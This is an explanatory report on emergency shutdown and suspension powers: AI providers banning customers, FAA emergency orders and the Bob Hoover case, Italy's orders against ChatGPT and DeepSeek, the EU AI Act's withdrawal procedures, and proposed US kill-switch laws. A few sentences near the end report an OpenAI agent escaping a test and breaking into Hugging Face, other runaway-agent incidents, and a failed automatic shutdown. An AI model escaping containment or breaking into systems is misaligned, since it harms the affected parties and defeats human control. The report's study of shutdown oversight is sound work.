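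The case for discretion is weakest where customers cannot easily switch to a rival. A person who uses a chatbot to plan meals can switch in minutes, but a firm that has built a product on one model has to adapt its instructions to another and test the results. Anthropic allows at least 60 days for this when it retires a model and urges customers to start testing early, yet a firm that it bans may get no time. The developer's blog post *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs, and Billing Separately* cites reports of whole companies losing access to Claude at once. The evidence for those cases is thin, but Anthropic's totals would not show whether they happened.

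Customers can partly protect themselves by keeping a second provider or an open-weight model ready, but this costs money and the alternative may not be as good. Because only a few companies offer the most capable models, a ban from one of them can put a firm at a real disadvantage.

The safeguards for a suspended customer should depend on how much the customer stands to lose. For a day-old free account, a form and a one-line reason are enough. A business that runs its product on a model should get specific reasons when the suspension takes effect, a named person to contact and a decision from a different reviewer within a few days. If nobody is in danger, as with an unpaid bill or a disputed contract term, the company could wait for that decision before cutting off access.

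## Emergency orders in US aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a pilot immediately, which may take away their livelihood. US law lets the pilot ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, to decide within days whether there was really an emergency. Pilots have rarely won these challenges, largely because NTSB judges must assume that the FAA's accusations are true.

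### How section 44709 works

Pilots, mechanics, airlines and repair shops need certificates from the FAA. Section 44709 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets the FAA amend, suspend or revoke a certificate when safety requires it. The FAA must always tell the holder its reasons. In a non-emergency case, it must also let the holder answer the charges first. An appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board then suspends the order, so a pilot can keep flying until the Board decides.

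In an emergency, the FAA can act against a certificate holder before hearing the holder's answer. If it tells the National Transportation Safety Board that safety requires the order to take effect immediately, an appeal no longer suspends the order. The holder can challenge the emergency finding, the order itself or both. A successful challenge to the emergency finding suspends the order while the rest of the case continues.

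The statute sets three deadlines, and the Board's rules add others. The current rules are in *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

| Step | Deadline in the statute | Deadline in the Board's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Holder challenges the emergency finding | 48 hours after receiving the order | 2 days, leaving out weekends and holidays |
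| FAA replies | None | 2 days |
| Judge rules on the emergency | 5 days after the challenge | 5 days, apparently also leaving out weekends and holidays |
| Holder appeals against the order itself | None | 10 days |
| Judge holds a full hearing | None | 30 days after the appeal arrives |
| Board makes its final decision | 60 days after the appeal | No separate limit |

The Board's way of counting time can add four days to a challenge. If a pilot receives an order on a Friday, the 48 hours end on Sunday, but the Board would accept a challenge until Tuesday. The judge would then have until the following Tuesday to rule, 11 days after the order. The statute has no exception for weekends, and the Board acknowledges in its rules that it cannot extend the 48 hours, so a careful lawyer would file by Sunday.

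The judge rules on the emergency finding from documents the parties exchange, without a hearing, and the holder cannot appeal that ruling to the full Board. The order itself gets a full hearing, and the judge announces a decision at the end of it. The loser then has two days to appeal to the Board's five members, and the written arguments take up to 12 more days. If the hearing took place on day 30, the members would have about 16 days left to decide.

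The Pilot's Bill of Rights of 2012 requires the FAA to give the certificate holder its investigation report, except for material such as informants' names and sensitive security information. If the FAA fails to do so without good cause, the judge must dismiss the case. The law also allows appeals to a federal district court. According to NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings*, the court must give the decision to act immediately a "substantive independent and expedited review". The emergency order stays in effect during that appeal.

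### The Bob Hoover case

Congress added the review of the emergency finding in 2000, after a long dispute over Bob Hoover, a celebrated airshow pilot. FAA inspectors watched him perform in Oklahoma City in 1992 and reported two months later that he had flown badly and looked frail. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*, which criticizes the 2000 law, describes what followed. Independent doctors and a psychiatrist appointed by the FAA found Hoover fit to fly, but the agency grounded him in April 1993. Doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, also found him fit, while two doctors at Georgetown University supported the FAA without examining him. The agency returned his medical certificate, then immediately revoked it in December 1993.

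Hoover lost his certificate for two and a half years, though he kept flying in other countries. *President's Position*, a column from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), credits the FAA's head, David Hinson, with getting him flying again in the United States. His new certificate required a yearly neurological examination, so the FAA had not conceded that its doubts about his health were baseless. Most of the published detail comes from Hoover's supporters.

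Before 2000, a pilot whose certificate the FAA had revoked by emergency order could appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, which had to decide within 60 days but could not suspend the order in the meantime. A federal appeals court could review the emergency finding but usually deferred to the FAA. AOPA's *Issue Brief* argued that the agency was using its emergency power too freely, because emergency cases had more than doubled as a share of the Board's enforcement cases since 1989. A speaker at a U.S. House hearing reported criticism that the FAA used emergency revocations to pressure people into giving up their certificates.

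In April 2000 Congress gave certificate holders the right to challenge the emergency finding within 48 hours and gave the Board five days to rule on the challenge. It kept the 60-day limit for the whole appeal but counted it from the holder's appeal instead of from the FAA's notice to the Board.

### A dispatcher's suspension

Baird, a Continental Airlines dispatcher, was one of the first people to use the new procedure. Dispatchers plan flights and share responsibility for their safety with the captain. The FAA had audited training records at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, where Baird had studied, and found that the records did not prove some students had completed enough hours. It took action against about 35 people.

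AVweb gives the sequence in her case:

1. In March 2000, Baird learned of the audit and promptly wrote to the FAA. She supplied certified details of her training from the university.
2. The FAA did not reply for about five months, and she went on working. It did not accuse her of breaking any rule, and she had not been involved in any accident.
3. On August 17 the FAA suspended her certificate by emergency order.
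4. Baird challenged the emergency finding.
5. On August 29, Chief Judge William Fowler ruled against her.

Judge Fowler found the FAA's silence "quite dismaying" and thought the agency should have told Baird what was missing from her records. But at that stage the rules required him to accept as true the claim that nobody could show she was fully qualified, and they did not let him weigh her certified records, which addressed that exact point. An unqualified dispatcher was a serious safety problem, so he left the emergency order in place.

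### How often challenges succeed

None of the first 24 challenges succeeded. Fowler rejected six on procedural grounds, including one that missed the 48-hour deadline, and ruled against the other 18. In October 2000, AVweb asked him what circumstances could justify suspending an order, and he replied, "It would be hard to think of any." By the winter of 2002–2003, the FAA had won all of the more than 130 reviews, according to a lawyers' newsletter quoted in AIN's *Aviation Lawyer Group Blasts Hoover Law*.

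Under the Board's first rules, a judge could overrule the FAA only if the agency had abused its discretion. The Board dropped this test in 2003 and told its judges to decide for themselves whether emergency action was appropriate. It explained in the Federal Register (2003) that it had its own expertise in aviation safety and did not need to defer so heavily to the FAA. Holders then began to win occasionally. In 2011, AOPA put the FAA's success rate at 95%. AOPA was campaigning for a rule change at the time, but its figure is the most recent available.

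Few certificate holders now challenge the finding that an emergency exists. NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) counts 90 emergency appeals and 14 such challenges in the year to September 2025, but does not give the outcomes. In 39 cases the holder gave up the fast timetable, presumably to gain time to prepare, even though an emergency order normally remains in force while the holder waits.

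A certificate holder can lose a challenge to the FAA's claim of an emergency and still win the case, so the low success rate of these challenges does not show that nearly all the emergency orders were correct. The FAA revoked the certificate of the airline Air Trek by emergency order, but the Board found in 2009 that the agency's case was unsupported and later made it pay legal fees. AIN's *NTSB Judge Dismisses A&P/IA Emergency Revocation* (2009) reported that the Board's chief judge had dismissed an emergency order issued against a New Jersey mechanic after a small plane's nose gear collapsed.

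### Why judges assume the facts

The judge still decides only whether the FAA's allegations, if true, justify acting at once. Some kinds of conduct meet this test almost automatically. The Board's examples from 2003 include flying while impaired, flying during a suspension and repeatedly falsifying records. Other cases need more thought, such as when an airline has promised to fix its faults and the FAA decides it has waited long enough.

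Certificate holders can submit evidence about the emergency, as long as it does more than deny the charges. NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012), a proposal to clarify the procedure, describes a pilot whom the FAA accused of leaving a random drug test before finishing it. He showed that he had passed a breath test and then, within about three hours, a drug test at the same facility, at his own expense. This evidence suggested that he was not an immediate danger, though it did not disprove the charge of refusing a test, and the judge ruled for him.

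Pilots' groups wanted the Board to drop the assumption, but the Board refused in the final version of the *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012), mainly for practical reasons. It had four judges for the whole country, and arranging a hearing and writing a decision within five days would be very difficult. Telephone hearings would make it harder to judge whether a witness was honest. The certificate holder would also get a full hearing within 30 days anyway.

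These are good reasons not to hold a hearing, but they don't explain why a judge could not read documents that contradict the FAA. The National Air Transportation Association, which represents aviation businesses, suggested a compromise that would have given Baird a real chance: the judge would presume the allegations were true unless the holder produced evidence to rebut them. The Transport Workers Union proposed the test courts use for temporary orders, under which the FAA would have to show that it was likely to win. The Board answered that its judges already do something similar. But a judge who must assume the FAA's allegations are true cannot properly assess who is likely to win a dispute about them.

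Safety also supports the assumption. If a judge wrongly suspends an order after reading a few conflicting statements, an unfit pilot may carry passengers the next day. A wrongly grounded pilot loses a month or two of income and may lose a job, which is a serious harm, but a smaller one than a crash. This safety argument is much weaker when the FAA has waited a long time to act. In one of the first 24 cases, it revoked a charter pilot's certificate over flights made 17 months earlier. Fowler upheld the emergency finding, reasoning that "emergency" can mean a serious situation even if it is not urgent.

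The FAA may also have a tactical reason to call an old case an emergency. The Board's stale-complaint rule lets holders seek dismissal of many charges more than six months old, unless the FAA says the holder is unqualified. Hassing complains in *Acting unethically?* that the agency sometimes investigates for months or years, then alleges a lack of qualification and issues an emergency revocation to get around the rule.

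### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX 9

The FAA uses a different procedure when the danger comes from a type of aircraft. On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused emergency exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The next day the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel. Each plane could fly again once its operator had inspected it and made any necessary repairs using an FAA-approved method. The agency approved the final method on January 24, and the first planes returned to service two days later.

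An airworthiness directive is a rule for every aircraft of a given design, so the 48-hour challenge under section 44709 did not apply. An airline that objected would have had to go to a federal appeals court. If the FAA had instead suspended Boeing's certificate for the design by emergency order, Boeing could have challenged the emergency finding before the Board, according to the eCFR.

The lack of a quick review harmed the airlines less than it would harm a pilot. The defect was physical, and anyone with access to a plane could look for it. The directive covered every operator under US jurisdiction, so no airline could complain that the FAA had singled it out. It also set out what the airlines had to do to fly again, though they had to wait for the approved method. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models also lasted 18 days, but the government never published the conditions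 for lifting them.

An order to shut down an AI model concerns a product and its defects, like an airworthiness directive that grounds a type of aircraft. But only one company may make and host the model, in which case the order affects that company as directly as revoking a pilot's certificate affects the pilot. US courts generally require individual hearings for decisions about particular parties but not for general rules, so they would probably treat an order against one developer's model more like a certificate revocation than an airworthiness directive.

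### The constitutional test

The US Constitution forbids the government to take away someone's liberty or property without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out three factors for deciding how much process is due:

- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much additional safeguards would reduce it
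- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of those safeguards

George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing, and the Court ruled against him. Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, so losing them was usually less disastrous than losing welfare payments. The decisions rested mostly on written medical reports, which made a hearing with witnesses less useful. Eldridge could also have a full hearing later and recover the money if he won. The Court was wary of overturn rates too, because the rates cited in the case ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions were counted.

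In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that required inspectors to order a surface mine closed immediately if a violation put the public in immediate danger or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. Mine operators objected that they had no hearing first, but the Court held that public safety can justify acting before a hearing. It relied on the law's specific description of the dangers, which limited what inspectors could do, and on the operators' right to a prompt review. An operator could ask for temporary relief, receive an answer within five days, and go to court if the request was denied.

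Mine operators get a better review of closure orders than pilots get of emergency orders. The mining law allows temporary relief after a local hearing if the operator shows that it is likely to win and that reopening the mine would not endanger the public. Congress therefore thought the merits could be considered within five days. However, the reviewer belongs to the Interior Department, which also issues the closure orders, whereas the NTSB is independent of the FAA.

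The Court accepted that inspectors would sometimes close a safe mine by mistake. It was judging the law as a whole, before the operators had challenged any particular closure, so an operator could still argue that the government had treated it unfairly in its own case.

### Applying the factors to a hosted model

If a regulator orders a developer to switch off a model that it hosts, the private interest is large, since the developer immediately loses its income from the model and may permanently lose customers and market share. Eldridge, by contrast, could recover his missed payments. This difference favours a faster review than he received.

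The customers' losses would probably count for less in court. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents had no constitutional right to a hearing before the government withdrew their nursing home's approval for public funding. A hospital that relied on the model would be in a similar position, because the order would target the developer. Congress could still give customers a right to be heard.

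The risk of a mistake depends on the evidence. If the regulator has a test showing that the model helps users attack power stations, its experts can repeat the test before the regulator issues the order, and the developer can check it soon afterwards. Mistakes are more likely when the regulator relies on a prediction about what the developer might do, because the developer often knows facts that would change the prediction.

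The government's interest is strongest when the harm is imminent and the order would prevent it. It is weaker if users can get the same capability from another model, or if the regulator has known about the problem for months. Asking the developer for a written reply within a few hours adds little risk unless a warning would help someone cause the harm. Holding a full hearing first would be much riskier, because the model might keep running for weeks.

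Together, the factors would probably allow an immediate shutdown based on specific evidence of imminent danger, if a prompt hearing followed. In a dispute over contract terms, they would support holding the hearing first. Judge Lin weighed the same kinds of factors when she ruled that the Pentagon should have heard Anthropic before labelling it a security risk. Constitutional due process applies only to the government, so an AI company does not normally owe it to a customer it bans.

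### How far the comparison holds

Aviation judges can rule within five days partly because the standards are settled. The FAA has detailed rules for pilots and aircraft, and publishes criteria for deciding when a case is an emergency. The Board can also comment on its judges' emergency rulings when it decides the full appeal, and those comments bind judges in later cases. AI regulators have no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is, so two competent judges could disagree about whether the same test results showed an emergency.

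The Board is also expert and independent. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974, and by September 2025 it had investigated about 153,000 aviation accidents and incidents in the United States. These investigations help show which kinds of misconduct tend to lead to crashes. By comparison, the AI incident database that Perez used contained 1,213 cases, many involving systems unlike today's agents. The Board has only three judges, and its post for a chief judge is vacant. An AI tribunal might also need few judges if shutdown orders stayed rare, but they would need technical staff from the start.

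AI cases could be easier to judge than Hoover's in one respect, because the regulator, the developer and the tribunal can all run the same tests on a preserved model. Nobody could repeat Hoover's flight in Oklahoma City, and the doctors could not agree about his health.

Requiring judges to assume that the government's factual claims are true would be riskier for AI than it is for aviation. When the FAA says that a pilot flew drunk, the judge can recognise the danger without deciding whether the pilot did it. In an AI case, the parties may disagree about whether the danger exists. Under the aviation rule, a judge reviewing the Pentagon's designation would have had to assume that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, a claim the government later dropped.

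## European powers to withdraw AI systems, and Italy's orders

Italy became the first Western country to shut off ChatGPT in March 2023, when its data protection authority, the Garante, used privacy law to stop the service. The Garante tried to do the same to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. Separate powers under the EU's AI Act to withdraw AI systems and models from the market began to apply in August 2026. Like the FAA, European regulators can act first in an emergency and hear objections later, but no independent body has to check within days whether there was an emergency.

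### The ChatGPT order of March 2023

ChatGPT had a data breach on March 20, 2023. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, which in practice meant closing the service there. The Garante's president signed the order alone, under an internal rule for cases too urgent to wait for a board meeting. Such an order lapses unless the board ratifies it within about 30 days, and the board ratified this one on April 8.

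Garante Privacy's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023) gives four main reasons:

- OpenAI did not tell users, or the people whose data it had collected, how it used the data.
- It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms required them to be at least 13.

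The order took effect when OpenAI received it. The company had 20 days to report what it had done and answer the accusations. It could appeal to an ordinary court within 30 days, or 60 if it was based abroad. Disobeying such an order is a crime in Italy, punishable by three months to two years in prison. OpenAI blocked Italian users and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

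In a mailing-list discussion quoted by Benedetto (2023), the lawyer Carlo Blengino objected that the order contained no explanation of why the matter was too urgent for the board to meet. He had a point, since ChatGPT had been open to the public for four months and most of the listed faults had been there from the start. The breach was new, but it does not appear in the order. The danger to children was a better reason for haste, though the Garante did not say why it had become pressing that week.

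### How ChatGPT returned

OpenAI offered to meet on April 3, spoke to the board by video two days later and then asked it to lift the ban. On April 11 the board set nine conditions, which appear in full in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet the first seven by April 30:

- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training
- let people object to that use, whether or not they used ChatGPT
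- let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction was impossible
- show users the privacy notice before they registered
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data
- let users object to training on what they typed
- ask users their age and turn away those who said they were minors

OpenAI had longer to meet the other two conditions, which were to run an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15 and submit a plan for proper age checks by May 31. The Garante promised to suspend the ban once OpenAI had met the first seven conditions, and warned that it could act again if the changes were inadequate.

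*ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* (Chan, 2023) reported that ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28. The episode lasted 29 days, ten more than Anthropic's loss of Fable 5 in 2026. In both cases the company negotiated with the authority that had stopped it, so no court decided whether the emergency was real. But the Garante published its conditions while the ban was in force, so anyone could check whether OpenAI had met them, and other chatbot companies could see what the Garante expected.

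### The fine and the Rome court

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign. It accused the company of failing to report the 2023 breach, training its models without first identifying a legal basis, failing to inform people adequately, having no way to verify users' ages and not running the earlier campaign as ordered.

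OpenAI challenged the decision in court in Rome. Filing the case automatically suspended the campaign, and in March 2025 the judge stayed the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. A guarantee ensures the regulator can still collect a fine if it wins, but it would not undo the harm from a dangerous model that kept running during an appeal.

On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision to fine OpenAI because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it. Under EU privacy law, a company that handles data across several member states normally answers to one lead authority, in the country of its main EU office. OpenAI had no EU office when ChatGPT launched, so any national authority could act. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's main EU office on February 15, 2024, about three weeks after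 the Garante opened formal proceedings and more than eight months before it decided on the fine.

The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before February 15. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national authorities. According to that opinion, an unfinished case moves to the new lead authority. The judge also thought it would be backwards to examine whether each violation had ended in order to determine who could investigate it. Regulators in other countries had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

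The court did not consider OpenAI's nine other arguments. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* cites the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who pointed out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with privacy law. So three years after the ban, no judge had assessed the Garante's main accusations.

The judgment does not rule out another emergency order. The court noted that a national authority can take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, even if another country's authority is the lead authority on the case. Article 66 of the General Data Protection Regulation limits these measures to three months, so the Garante could still block ChatGPT quickly but not indefinitely.

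### DeepSeek stays online

DeepSeek's app became popular around the world in January 2025. On January 28 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it how they used personal data. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, that they had removed the app from Italian stores and that EU privacy law did not apply to them.

The Garante found that people in Italy could still use DeepSeek's website, and on January 30 it ordered the companies to stop processing those users' data. This time the whole board made the decision. The reasons in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) include the companies' failure to answer its main questions, an incomplete privacy policy available only in English, the storage of data in China and the lack of a representative in the EU. The order calls the restriction "definitive" but also describes the investigation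 as unfinished. It dates the privacy policy ten months after the order itself, presumably a typing error.

DeepSeek had the same right of appeal as OpenAI. Both orders directed appeals to the court where the company was based, although both companies were based outside Italy, DeepSeek in Hangzhou and OpenAI in San Francisco. OpenAI's case against its fine went to a court in Rome.

The order had little effect. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the companies had removed the app from the Italian stores before the order was issued, and that people who had already downloaded it could still use it. The website also remained open. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers but could not require them to block the site, because no Italian law gave it that power for privacy violations, though such laws exist for pirated football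 and illegal betting.

Italy's competition and consumer authority (AGCM) investigated whether DeepSeek adequately warned users about false answers. On December 10, 2025, during the investigation, officials typed "how are you?" into DeepSeek and received a friendly answer. The company attended a hearing and promised to add a permanent warning in Italian and translate its terms of use, according to AGCM (2025). These would be its first changes to its site for a particular country.

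DeepSeek was willing to work with an Italian regulator that wanted changes to its service, but did not close the site when another wanted it to stop. It had no office in Europe and ran no advertising campaigns in Italy, so it had little to lose there. OpenAI was selling subscriptions and had just set up its Irish subsidiary. This difference in incentives probably explains the companies' different responses better than the wording of the two orders does. Neither order could have affected copies of DeepSeek's open models on other people's computers.

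### How the AI Act withdraws a risky system

The AI Act treats AI systems partly like other products that can be unsafe, such as toys and machines. Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale and can order them off the market. Article 79 sets out what they do when an AI system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 79* gives the steps:

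1. The authority evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. It involves the bodies that protect fundamental rights if those are at risk.
2. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders its operator to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The operator gets at most 15 working days.
3. If the operator does not do enough, the authority restricts, bans or withdraws the system in its own country as a provisional measure.
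4. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. It must explain the violation and the risk, and include the operator's arguments.
5. If nobody objects in time, the measure counts as justified, and the other states must also restrict the system.

Article 81 applies if another state objects to the measure or the Commission thinks it is unlawful. The Commission consults the authority and the operator, then decides. If it approves the measure, every state must act against the system; otherwise, the first state must withdraw it. The deadlines are shorter for practices that the Act bans, such as manipulating people in harmful ways.

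| Step | Ordinary violation | Banned practice |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for objections, counted from the notification | 3 months | 30 days |
| Deadline for the Commission's ruling, counted from the notification | 6 months | 60 days |

The first step has no deadline, so a regulator without technical staff could spend months evaluating a system before any of these periods began.

### When the operator gets a hearing

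The operator's rights come from Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. The authority must send the operator its decision without delay, state the exact grounds for it, and explain how to challenge it and by when. Before deciding, the authority must normally give the operator at least ten working days to respond.

If the authority uses the full periods, the operator has ten working days to respond and another 15 to comply, a total of five weeks before a national ban. In an emergency, the authority can decide without waiting for a response and set a much shorter compliance deadline. It must then hear the operator "as soon as possible" and promptly review its decision.

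The Garante handled ChatGPT similarly under privacy law. It heard OpenAI six days after the order and revised its position six days after that. Article 18's weakness is that the operator first has to persuade the authority that made the decision. National courts provide independent review, and how quickly they can suspend an order depends on the country. But unlike an NTSB judge, a European authority reviewing its own emergency order can consider evidence that the facts behind the order were wrong.

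### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of work. Article 93 lets the Commission, through its AI Office, ask the provider of such a model to comply with its legal duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of one of the most powerful models offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Anthropic's talks with the US Commerce Department in June 2026 ended in a similar exchange, but the Commission's process would produce a formal decision.

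Article 93 calls these measures requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must have "serious and substantiated concern" before it requests measures against a systemic risk, but a withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect strong evidence before it upheld the withdrawal of a widely used model, but the looser wording still gives the provider fewer grounds to challenge one.

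Article 94 gives model providers the rights in Article 18, so the Commission must normally allow them ten working days to respond and can postpone the hearing in an emergency. A provider could challenge a binding measure before the EU's General Court. Suing does not automatically suspend the measure, but the court's president can order a stay.

### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, just before these powers began to apply. Under the new Article 75, only the AI Office can enforce the Act against the provider of a system built on that provider's own general-purpose model. The same applies to systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. There are exceptions, including for critical infrastructure, the police and the courts.

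ChatGPT falls into both groups. If an Italian market surveillance authority thought ChatGPT was dangerous, it could no longer withdraw the system under Article 79. It would have to send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the office would have up to four months to say whether it would act. National authorities keep their powers over a small company that builds an app on someone else's model, and over most businesses that only use ChatGPT.

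The AI Office must notify a country's authority before withdrawing a system from that country's market. *Article 75c* requires the office to formally close a case if it finds no grounds for a decision against the provider. This protection is useful because a company under an open-ended investigation can lose customers even if nobody proves a violation. A further act is still needed to settle some procedural details, such as what interrupts the limitation periods.

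The AI Office also received the powers in Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020. One of them lets an authority require internet companies to restrict access to a website if a product offered there poses a serious risk and nothing else works. That power would have helped the Garante with DeepSeek. The AI Office would have to show a serious risk to use it, though, and an incomplete privacy policy probably is not one.

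### Which powers apply in December 2026

Article 79 has applied since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, and the Commission's power under Article 93 started on the same day. For now, Article 79 covers fewer systems than it eventually will. According to a recital in the Act, reproduced by Springlex, the procedure is for high-risk systems, banned practices and risky systems that break the transparency rules. The National Law Review reported that the amendments postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Until those duties apply, an authority will struggle to show that such a system violates them.

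| Power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Emergency restriction under privacy law | In force; Italy has used it against ChatGPT and DeepSeek |
| Withdrawal under Articles 79 and 81 | In force, mainly for banned practices and breaches of the transparency rules |
| Restriction or withdrawal of a general-purpose model under Article 93 | In force |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | From December 2, 2027 |

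The amendments also added two banned practices, effective December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The bans cover AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider violates the bans if its system is meant to make such material, or if users can foreseeably get it to do so and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

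These bans may well produce the first withdrawals. Garante Privacy (2026) describes a formal warning in 2025 to people who used tools such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff to create deepfakes. Market surveillance authorities can now act against the tools themselves under the shorter deadlines. A national authority could handle an "undressing" app built on an open model, while the AI Office would handle Grok, because xAI makes both the chatbot and its model.

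Neither Article 79 nor Article 93 has yet led to a prominent withdrawal, which is unsurprising after four months. Outsiders could also miss a withdrawal, because the authorities send their notifications to each other.

### What the public can see

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, published its orders against OpenAI and DeepSeek in full, including its reasons and how to appeal, so outsiders know more about why Italy stopped ChatGPT in 2023 than about why the US government stopped Fable 5 in 2026.

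Its website is not a durable record, however. The decision to fine OpenAI disappeared from it after the court suspended the decision, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) noted. The Italian legal website Diritto Bancario still has a copy of Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Accusations that a court has put on hold can damage a company's reputation, which is a fair reason to stop displaying them. But the Garante could have kept the decision online with a note about the appeal, so that anyone judging its conduct could see its defeats as well.

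The EU lists dangerous consumer products on a public website called Safety Gate. When a national authority acts against a product, such as a toy that could choke a child or a charger that could catch fire, the site shows the product, the danger, the measure taken and the country that reported it. Shoppers can look up what they own, and authorities in other countries can search for the same product.

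Article 79 requires national authorities to send the Commission and the other member states much of the same information, and more, but it does not require anyone to publish it. An AI system that poses a serious risk to health or safety might still appear on Safety Gate, because Regulation 2019/1020 uses the same alert network for products. A system that discriminated against job applicants would fit the site less well, though the companies using it would need the warning as much as the owner of a faulty charger does.

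The notification may contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but a short public entry, like the one for the invented agent Courier 3.1, could omit them. Twenty-seven countries already publish short entries of this kind for ordinary products through Safety Gate.

### Are the deadlines too slow?

In the six months the Commission may take to rule on a national ban, the provider might replace the model twice, and a small company might go bankrupt. Defenders of the procedure can reply that the national ban applies in the meantime. The review only determines whether the rest of the EU must follow, and any other country that finds the same fault can start its own procedure without waiting.

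That works well for people in the country that acted, but less well for people elsewhere, since a hosted system can harm users in all 27 member states on the same day. It does not help a wrongly banned provider, because the ban stays in force while the Commission considers it. The provider has to rely on Article 18 and the national courts for anything faster.

The 2026 amendments weaken the reply further for the most widely used chatbots. If only the AI Office can act against a provider, there may be no national ban under the Act to protect people during the four months the office has to answer a request. But the office can act across the EU without waiting to see whether other states object, and a provider deals with one regulator instead of 27. Whether this is faster will depend on how many staff the office has and how willing it is to act against large companies.

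National privacy authorities can still step in, because the AI Act leaves privacy law intact. Italy's authority, the Garante, stopped ChatGPT, negotiated conditions for its return and allowed it to resume, all in less time than the AI Act allows for objections to a ban on a prohibited practice, though it was dealing with a company that wanted to return.

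## Shutdown powers proposed in California and Congress

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down promptly and completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, the AI safety law he signed a year later, does not include that requirement. Newsom changed course after several incidents with runaway AI agents, and in September he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

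Four proposals would give a state or the federal government explicit power to stop a dangerous model: a report to Governor Newsom, two bills in Congress and an outline for a third bill. None had become law by early December 2026.

### California's emergency order

California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on November 18. The report recommends that the state be able to order a shutdown when it has a credible reason to believe there is an imminent threat that the company cannot or will not address. The order would take effect at once and stay in force while a court reviewed it. For less urgent problems, the state would issue corrective orders, which a company could contest before they took effect.

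The second half of the trigger limits the state's power by requiring it to consider the company's own response, so a developer that fixed a fault quickly could avoid a shutdown. In practice, an official would often have to call the company before ordering a shutdown, which would give it a little notice. But the word "cannot" would let the official skip the call if the official thinks no fix could arrive in time.

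The report also recommends that each developer have a layered containment protocol, a plan with several levels of defence that can end in a shutdown. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that these protocols must be verified. This requirement is useful because OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed during its September incident.

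The report does not name the official who would decide. The choice of official determines who has to sign the reasons for a shutdown, whom the company can call, and how far removed the decision is from the governor's political staff. The agency consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is one candidate. Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in San Francisco, so whoever gets the power could cut off users far outside California.

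### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on July 23, 2026. According to DW, OpenAI's chief executive had admitted a day earlier that one of the company's agents had escaped a test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The bill's text is dated July 13, so the incident explains the attention the bill received better than why it was written.

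The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power. They must be able to:

- stop the model from producing output
- end all users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts or kinds of use
- shut the system down

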